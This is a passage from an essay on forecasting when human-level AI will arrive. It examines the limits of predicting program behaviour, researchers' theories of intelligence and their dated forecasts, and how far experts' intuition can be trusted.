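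1. It takes the text of any program as its input.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text.
3. It does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever".

When this second program runs on its own text, it stops only if the checker answered "runs for ever", and it runs for ever only if the checker answered "finishes". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

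The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to essentially every question about what programs compute. For example, anyone who could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "yes" could also solve Turing's problem. To find out whether a program finishes, they would remove its existing output and add a last instruction to print "yes". The altered program prints "yes" exactly when the original finishes.

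Often the only way to learn what a program does is to run it. Even that may not be enough, because a program that is still running after a week might stop a minute later or never stop.

Only some of this applies to AI. Turing and Rice proved that no method works for every program, but people can still analyse many particular programs. A language model with a cap on the length of its answer always finishes, because it produces text in small pieces and does a limited amount of arithmetic for each. Anyone can therefore find out how it will respond to a given prompt by running it.

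In practice, nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts that are 100 pieces long. Sampling is enough for many purposes. A tester who draws 1,000 questions at random from a large collection can estimate a model's score on the whole collection to within about three percentage points, without knowing how the model works. But she will learn little about different kinds of question, and she will almost certainly miss something the model does once in a million prompts.

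Even without the limits Turing proved, forecasters couldn't run or sample the models they want to know about, because nobody has trained them yet. They have to infer what next year's model will do from what earlier models did. There is no theorem showing that this must fail or how well it will work.

### What experts believed about fast algorithms

Computer scientists also have beliefs about which problems a computer can solve quickly, and in October 2026 two of the best-known turned out to be false. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, so a list a thousand times longer takes a million times as long. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method for this takes about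 *n*³ steps for *n* points.

In decades of work on both problems, researchers had found only improvements too small to lower the exponents 2 and 3. They came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used these assumptions, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Claude also checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

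The savings are tiny in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1.6% less than *n*², and the new method's overhead would probably add far more work than that saves. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the lower exponent halved the work.

Such small improvements matter here because the hypotheses were claims of impossibility. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could get below an exponent of 2 by any fixed amount, and an exponent of 1.9992 refutes that as thoroughly as 1.5 would. The first improvement is also a poor guide to how far later ones will go. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) from 3 to about 2.81. By early October 2026 it had fallen below 2.372, and that month OpenAI lowered it to 2.25.

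Not everyone in the field had been certain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that researchers proposed the hypotheses to test them, but also that many had come to regard a closely related problem, to which both 3SUM and shortest paths can be reduced, as one of the most reliably hard in the field. The two had tried a similar approach themselves, with different algebraic identities, and failed. The algorithm that finally worked modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so the main ingredient had been available for 44 years.

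Experts may believe something can't be done largely because clever people have tried for a long time and failed. That was much of the evidence for both hypotheses, and nobody had proved either one. Someone who says that AI cannot do a certain job without a fundamental breakthrough usually has the same sort of evidence, and often less of it. None of this shows how much computing human-level AI will need.

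Experts were more divided over the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns the puzzle of finding out whether a formula can be satisfied by making each of its variables either true or false. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in late October 2026. Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that his first reaction was surprise. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated.

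### Which way the mistakes go

In all three of these cases, the accepted view was too pessimistic about what computers could do. Matrix multiplication supplies a mistake in the other direction. The smallest exponent anyone could hope for is 2, since simply writing down the answer takes *n*² steps. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, his colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that clever enough algorithms could get arbitrarily close to it. OpenAI's proof of November 2026 puts the limit at 2.25. (The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has a rival argument that it is 2 after all, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.)

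Misjudging how the mind works can also make predictions either too early or too late. People overlook the work involved in seeing and walking, so they expect machines to manage these sooner than they do. They notice nearly all the effort in research mathematics, but on Moravec's account it may feel hard only because human brains are badly suited to it. Its difficulty for people therefore doesn't show that it is close to the limit of what any machine could do. Ngo wrote in 2021 that Moravec's paradox "also cuts the other way", since machines had already mastered chess and Go.

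The results of 2026 support his view. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that in October an OpenAI model resolved 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems in mathematics. It worked mostly from a single prompt per problem, and solutions took about three hours' worth of computing on average. Surveyed researchers had not expected AI to solve a problem at the level of the Millennium Prize until about 2054.

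The critic is therefore right that experts have a poor sense of how hard tasks are for machines, but this is a reason to spread the probabilities more widely, not to move every date later. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will need about ten more years to master some task, and is 80% sure that she is right to within a factor of 1.5, or roughly 7 to 15 years. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she is giving about a 1% chance that it will take less than five years. Then she reads Nisbett and Wilson, becomes less confident in her judgement and widens the factor to 3. Her range is now roughly 3 to 30 years, and the chance of less than five years and the chance of more than twenty each rise to about 21%.

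The critic has a better case for late dates when the forecast is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because HLMI doesn't arrive until AI can do the hardest task. If AI masters mathematics thirty years early but a plumbing robot arrives thirty years late, the early success doesn't offset the delay. If experts overestimate the difficulty of some tasks and underestimate that of others, across hundreds of tasks, the ones they underestimated will delay HLMI. However, AI that is unexpectedly good at research might help engineers build the robot sooner. The argument is also much weaker for a looser threshold such as Alexander's.

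## Whether leading researchers' theories of intelligence give dates

The critic's second premise is that nobody has a theory of intelligence. Several leading researchers think they have one, or a good part of one, and most of them have said when they expect human-level AI. But their dates mostly don't come from their theories.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most exact of these theories comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, receives observations and collects a numerical reward. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other problem that a computer program could describe. Their measure is

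Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence.
- *E* contains every environment that a program can describe and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
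- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with each extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

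The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

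The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in. In a language with chess built in, chess might need only 3 bits and get a weight of 1/8, and Deep Blue would look far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter thought the choice would matter little among reasonable languages. But in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg called the choice of language an unresolved part of the problem and said he had come to see human intelligence as the natural reference point.

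To get a date from this theory, a forecaster would need to know how today's systems score, how fast the scores are rising and what a person would score. No program can calculate *K* in general, for much the same reason that none can solve Turing's halting problem. To be sure she has the shortest program, a tester has to rule out all the shorter ones, including those still running. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute. They also wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the field would lack reliable ways to measure progress, which is close to the critic's point.

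The lack of a known human score is an even bigger gap. *Universal Intelligence* says it is hard to know how well people would do in complex environments, and suggests they might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the brain is specialised for the human senses. Without knowing the human score, nobody can use the measure to predict when AI will reach it.

The theory is more useful for deciding what to build than for predicting dates. Hutter had already described a perfect agent, AIXI, which predicts its environment as well as possible and searches for the actions that will earn the most reward. No computer could run it. But Legg told Patel that language models are very good predictors, so that part of the work is already done, and that they still lacked search. He also thought they lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a particular fact at once and recall it the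 next day. That idea came from comparing models with the brain, since the formula has no term for memory.

### Where Legg's date came from

Legg chose his date before he developed his theory. He formed his view in about 2001, after *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought this growth would make algorithms that could use so much computing power and data increasingly valuable, so people would probably discover some. Developers in the 2020s could then start training models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he guessed would eventually lead to AGI.

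Legg's forecast extrapolates a trend and then adds a judgement. He expected a discovery without being able to say what it would be, which is the kind of forecast Popper's argument seemed to forbid. That part proved correct, because deep learning and the transformer are algorithms of the kind he expected. The writer Gwern groups Legg with Moravec and Kurzweil, and treats GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence that they were right.

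The step from data to AGI is weaker. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in less than a billion words in eighty years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words in 2020. Developers had passed Legg's threshold by then, at least for text, but his argument gives no particular reason to expect AGI eight years later rather than three or thirty.

At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast for human-level AI as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its most likely year was 2025. In an interview the same year, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts have similar midpoints, but the curve reaches 90% in the later 2030s rather than 2050. He also expected someone to build an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision,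 hearing, movement and language, within eight years. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022.

Legg now forecasts what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* notes that in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had already arrived.

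Legg's figure is the same as in 2011, but his old forecast would now give a much lower one. His 2011 figures put 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028, or about 4 points a year. By September 2026, nearly nine years of that decade had passed without AGI, leaving about 5 points before the start of 2028 and 50 after it. Someone who had learned nothing else since 2011 should therefore have put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 5 in 55, or 9%. Legg's 50% represents odds about ten times higher. Part of the difference may come from an easier target, since "human-level" was vague in 2011 and minimal AGI is a modest version of it. The rest must come from what he has seen AI systems do.

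### What four other researchers think is missing

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that an intelligent system needs a world model to plan. Such a model predicts what will happen next, especially as a result of the system's own actions. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed training world models on video. They would predict an abstract summary of the next scene and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf. In his view, the text that language models learn from leaves out most of how the physical world works. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that scaling up language models will not be enough for human-level AI.

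In early 2024, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. By that count, developers were then far from Legg's threshold. The comparison may not mean much, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and people born blind grow up perfectly intelligent. But it shows that even a forecast from data trends depends on a view about which data matters.

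LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. He added that it could take much longer, because things in AI almost always take longer than people expect. That argument rests on past cases and would apply just as well if his theory of intelligence were wrong.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks intelligence means learning from experience to achieve goals, as an animal does when it acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In a 2025 interview he objected that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world that could show it to be wrong. He regards language as a small addition to what animals already do, and thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding people.

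In talks during the 2010s, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. He reasoned that powerful enough hardware would exist by about 2030 and that researchers might then need another ten years to find the algorithms. The hardware date is based on a trend, but the ten years are a guess. His theory of intelligence, which centers on learning from experience, could be right whether finding the algorithms takes two years or fifty.

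François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone shows little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. By this definition, a person who plays decent chess after ten games is more intelligent than a program that needed ten million. Chollet directly disagrees with Legg and Hutter, whose measure counts the reward an agent earns and deducts nothing for what its developers built in.

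Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer models had begun to adapt to tasks they had not seen before. He used his theory to judge which results to take seriously, so it had some influence on his estimate, but neither figure came from the theory itself.

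Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in 2023 that a language model cannot predict text really well without understanding the reality that produced it. By November 2025 he was stressing that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less of a feel for the subject than a student who did well after 100 hours. He thought that making models a hundred times larger would help but would not transform them, and that the field needed a new period of research.

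Sutskever expected that a system able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He said he had ideas about why people generalise better than AI systems, but was not free to discuss them. If his estimate rests on those ideas, as it may, outsiders cannot check it.

### Hassabis's missing abilities and the 1911 test

Demis Hassabis mostly lists what current systems can't do, rather than offering a theory of intelligence. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 he named learning continuously from new experience, remembering things reliably over long tasks, and reasoning without basic mistakes. Legg had also listed memory in 2023, when he saw "relatively clear paths" to fixing most such shortcomings.

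A forecaster can use a list like this to calculate a probability. If researchers have an 80% chance of solving each of the three problems within three years, and the chances are independent, the chance that they solve all three in that time is 0.8³, or about 51%. With five problems, it would be about 33%. The result depends on whether the list is complete and how the forecaster arrived at the 80%.

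Hassabis has not published a calculation of this kind, and the changes in his dates suggest he didn't use one. In December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and by October he said two or three years. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to the progress of AI agents, but does not report that anyone had solved the problems on his list. He described himself as "updating nearer and nearer". A run of good news can justify this, but a forecaster who expects to move her date nearer next month should already be giving the nearer date.

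Hassabis's proposed test is more original. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, "that would be AGI", Hassabis said in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The cut-off date is meant to stop the system from repeating a theory it has read about. To pass, the system would also have to produce a new explanation and not just prove somebody else's conjecture, which brings the test close to Deutsch's idea of intelligence.

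The test would be awkward to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training text. The testers would also have to avoid hinting at the answer, and even asking for a theory in which gravity bends space and time would reveal much of it.

Even a perfect version of the test would have little to do with jobs, because almost no human could pass it. AI might take over most office work and still fail. Under Legg's definitions, devising a theory like general relativity requires full AGI. If his 50% chance of minimal AGI is for about the start of 2028, his central estimate for full AGI is between 2031 and 2034, later than Hassabis's 2028 or 2029. Two founders of the same company therefore disagree by several years about roughly the same thing, although headlines about "AGI by 2028" make them seem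 to agree.

### How many researchers doubt that scaling is enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would use explicit rules and logic as well as trained networks.

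The sample leaned towards universities, where 67% of respondents worked. Respondents also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025), and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns that such respondents are self-selected. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure means 76% of about 150 to 170 people.

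The survey question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though commentators often cite this figure as evidence that it is far away. Legg, for example, said in 2023 that language models would need changes to their architecture, but in the same conversation he gave even odds of AGI by 2028. The survey is evidence against forecasts that assume more computing power will be enough, but it provides very little evidence about other forecasts.

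### When the theories conflict and the dates agree

Parts of these theories could be combined. For example, a system might learn from experience, as Sutton wants, by using a world model like LeCun's. But where the theories conflict, at most one can be right. If five theories exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, so the average is at most 20%. A date that depended entirely on one of them would therefore usually deserve little confidence, however sure the researcher was.

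But the dates don't seem to depend much on the theories. In September 2024 Sam Altman, who was confident deep learning would keep improving with scale, wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. LeCun, who thought scaling language models would never be enough, said the next month that this meant roughly six to nine years and was not far from his own estimate. Chollet's estimate of five years from 2025 is also close to Hassabis's 2028 or 2029, and to the early end of Sutskever's range.

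People can disagree about causes and still agree correctly about timing. Galileo and Kepler had incompatible explanations of the tides, but both could have used the same tide table. English monks compiled a table for London Bridge in the thirteenth century, long before anyone had a good theory of tides. However, the monks had thousands of observed tides to work from, while AI forecasters have no past arrivals of human-level AI to study.

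Agreement among researchers about the date is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers are probably all watching the same systems improve and hearing one another's estimates, so their agreement is only as good as the evidence they share. Even if five researchers had derived the same year from five incompatible theories, at least four of them would have reached it by faulty reasoning, so their agreement should not count as five confirmations.

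### What they predicted about language models

These theories do make claims about what language models can't do, and a few of those claims are precise enough to check. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because he thought no text explained this. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

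LeCun also had a mathematical argument that language models were doomed. They produce an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each piece of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but models now produce tens of thousands of pieces while working on a hard problem and often get it right. They can go back and correct mistakes, so one error doesn't have to make the final answer wrong. His broader claim that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI is still unresolved, and so is his 2023 prediction that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using models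 of this kind.

Legg predicted in 2023 that systems would not truly go beyond their training data until they had powerful search. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 went well beyond the training data, and the models behind such results typically explore and discard many lines of reasoning before they answer. If this counts as search, Legg was right. The same discoveries are some evidence against the view of the AAAI respondents who expected human-like reasoning to be at least half symbolic, because trained networks found the proofs and often the only clearly symbolic part was the program that checked them.

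Sutton's and Sutskever's claims are harder to assess. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. This is a kind of learning from experience, but the models don't keep learning from their daily work, as Sutton thinks they must. Sutskever complained that models generalise worse than people, but he gave no deadline or test for this claim.

Chollet did provide a test, and the outcome was mixed. He had argued that making language models larger would not be enough to solve ARC, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That June he helped launch a prize for solving it, partly because he thought the success of language models had drawn researchers away from the ideas needed for AGI. In December OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called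 this a genuine breakthrough and said o3 was a different kind of system from its predecessors.

That is a reasonable reply, and he may well have been right about the older models. But o3 appeared only six months after he launched the prize, and a forecaster who fully accepted his theory in June could not have known that the wait would be so short.

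## The case for trusting researchers' intuition

Researchers seem to rely more on judgement than on theory when they predict the date of human-level AI. Defenders of that judgement think it deserves some weight anyway. The people who build AI systems see evidence that outsiders often don't see until months later, and years of practice may have taught them to read it in ways they can't fully explain. On this view, dismissing every forecast made without a theory means losing useful information.

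In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. But he did not credit them with any special instinct. The first lesson that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) takes from the essay is to trust the trend lines, which anyone could have drawn.

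Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to defending intuition itself. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he discussed scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. He said people could "sense from the data" that scaling worked, although nobody had a satisfying explanation of why. 80,000 Hours gives company leaders some credit because they have the best view of the next generation of systems, but it expects progress to take longer than they say, perhaps by a few years.

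### What company researchers see first

OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the methods behind o1 secret for about ten months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training data before DeepMind published the answer in 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, gives these examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026).

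Company researchers also know about failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that a promising idea would not be enough to produce huge gains. The idea was to scale up trial-and-error training on tasks with many steps. He mentions another forecaster's scenario that partly depended on such gains.

Published evidence can be old by the time anyone reads it. The latest AI Impacts survey came out 21 months after researchers answered it.

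Developers can sometimes detect an ability before it shows in a model's answers. Amodei told Patel that models often seem to learn addition suddenly. But the probability a model gives to the right answer may have been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the model was still getting the sums wrong. Someone who could see those probabilities would have a reason to expect addition soon that someone who saw only the answers would lack.

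Shlegeris guesses that joining a leading AI company would teach him about as much that is useful for AI safety as seeing today what he will know in 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar estimates. He is unusually well connected, so most outsiders are probably further behind.

Insiders' knowledge has gaps too. They may know little about what rival companies are doing, and the success of ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it. A forum comment, *Of course AI company employees have the most hands-on experience*, adds that only a minority of insiders work on AI agents using unreleased models. The others may have less experience of running agents than a keen outsider.

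A 2.5-month lead matters a great deal for forecasting next spring's models, but it covers only 2% of a ten-year forecast. However, Shlegeris expects the lead to grow if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer has to release its best models quickly.

### Knowing without being able to say why

The best evidence that experts can know more than they can explain comes from outside AI. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had spent much of their careers on opposite sides of the subject, Kahneman studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes. Their 2009 paper on what they agreed on, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive.

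At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers then interviewed them about particular cases and pieced together the signs they had been using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who refused to act until the nurses could state their reasons would have lost valuable time.

This case also shows how to tell tacit knowledge from mere confidence. Blood tests soon showed whether a nurse was right. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the signs, and the researchers used those signs to train new staff.

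The same claim is harder to check for AI. The essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* compares its author's feel for language models to that of a mechanic who can diagnose an engine from a clicking noise but can't explain how. This author is a sceptic who became convinced, through long experience of programming with the models, that they are terrible at deep thinking. Amodei's experience led him to almost the opposite view. An outsider can't tell which of them is right from how confident each one feels.

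### Early hunches about scaling

Defenders can point to researchers who bet on scaling before there was conclusive evidence for it. Amodei began in AI at the Chinese company Baidu, where he worked on building the best speech recogniser he could. He found that simple changes, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer or giving it more data, consistently improved the results. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech, but between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other work, including games and robotics.

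He then wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things:

- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that a system can keep getting better at
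- two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable

Amodei says he has since seen very little that conflicts with the idea. He also says that as late as 2019 he gave it only about a 50% chance of being right.

These are recollections, and memory is unreliable about dates. Amodei places the document in 2017 but remembers that the first GPT model, released in June 2018, had just come out. In a16z's *Improving AI*, he says he became confident with GPT-2, in 2019.

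In a 2014 conference talk, Ilya Sutskever said that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a big enough dataset. He argued that neurons are slow, so the brain can take only about ten steps in a tenth of a second, and a network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person does in that time. A contributor to the forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls this sort of theorising simplistic and fanciful. Perhaps it is, but making networks bigger did succeed. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that people can give poor reasons for judgements they reached in some other way.

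Sutskever made the case again in a July 2017 email to Elon Musk, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* during a legal dispute. He wrote that neural networks had been the right approach all along but had needed modern hardware to work. He also wrote that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, but that researchers would find them once they could run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. Much of the progress since then fits this view quite well.

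However, in February 2016 he had told Musk almost the opposite. He wrote that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, and that talented people mattered more than large clusters of computers. He may simply have learned from another year and a half of experiments. But if AI had later stalled for lack of ideas, people would now be quoting the 2016 email as the far-sighted one.

His emails of June and July 2017 also contain dated predictions, and most of these failed:

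| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | Achieved in August 2017 |
| Completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | End of August 2017 | Missed by years |
| Get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, or to spin a pen or a pair of balls | December 2017 | Rubik's cube in October 2019, unreliably |
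| "Completely" solve robotics | July 2020 | Missed |
| Solve a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed by years |
| Win programming competitions consistently | July 2020 | Missed by about five years |
| Produce convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Debatable, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |

Sutskever also thought that AGI might be as little as six to eight years away. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm by having AI systems compete with one another in simulated worlds, but the largest advances of the next few years came from training networks to predict text. He was right that computing power would be decisive, but he could infer little from this about when particular advances would happen.

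Even this record is public only because of a lawsuit. Most researchers' hunches stay in private emails and conversations, so nobody can work out what share of them prove right. Suppose a hundred researchers each pick one of ten rival approaches at random, and one approach turns out to work. About ten researchers will have been right by luck, and they will go on to run successful companies and tell interviewers they knew it would work.

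One well-known failure began in 1984, when Douglas Lenat started having people enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He expected the program to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never did. Amodei told Patel that he himself had been wrong about most things, and that being right about 10% of them is enough to put someone well ahead of many people.

Still, Amodei had some basis for his bet. He had changed the size of many networks and watched what happened, which is a good way to learn how size affects them.

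### When intuition becomes skill

Kahneman and Klein think intuition is a form of recognition. The expert notices something familiar in a situation and remembers what it means. They conclude that this becomes a skill only if the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein had expected them to choose between two plans, but found that usually only one came to mind. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they saw a problem. This worked because a burning building often gives signs that it is about to collapse, and the commanders had learned these signs over more than a decade of fighting fires. They also found out quickly whether they had been right.

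Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition. In 2005, Philip Tetlock reported that highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

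People can't tell from how confident they feel whether their intuition is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

Another experiment is evidence against the defence of tacit knowledge. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test scores, then built a simple formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. If the clinicians had been adding valuable insight that the formulas lacked, replacing them should have made the diagnoses worse, but they mostly added inconsistency.

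Skill in one task may not carry over to a similar one. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and a financial analyst may understand a company well without knowing whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Aschenbrenner may be an example. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On* (2026), Philipp Dubach counts eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure as having come true by May 2026, and eight about politics and the economy as having proved false. The pattern is suggestive, but these totals don't show how many predictions of each kind Aschenbrenner made.

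Armstrong and Sotala draw on Kahneman and Klein's article and an earlier review by James Shanteau (1992) for a list of conditions that favour or hinder experts:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
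| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

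Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups, depending on the task. AI researchers probably belong in both too.

### From training runs to human-level AI

Researchers get the most practice at judging whether a training run will work. Sutskever wrote in a July 2017 email that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because it is hard to keep everything in mind when experiments are slower. Someone who runs such experiments one after another sees about 40 results a year, and many more if the experiments are smaller. The task repeats, the score is objective, and researchers have formulas to help them. Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes predict a model's average error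 to several significant figures.

These are good conditions for learning, but they don't guarantee skill at every version of the task. In a 2025 test by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, specialists in language AI read descriptions of two research ideas and guessed which had performed better. Their guesses were correct about 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They might have done better with their own experiments than with descriptions of other people's ideas. The largest training runs are also too rare for anyone to have had much practice with them.

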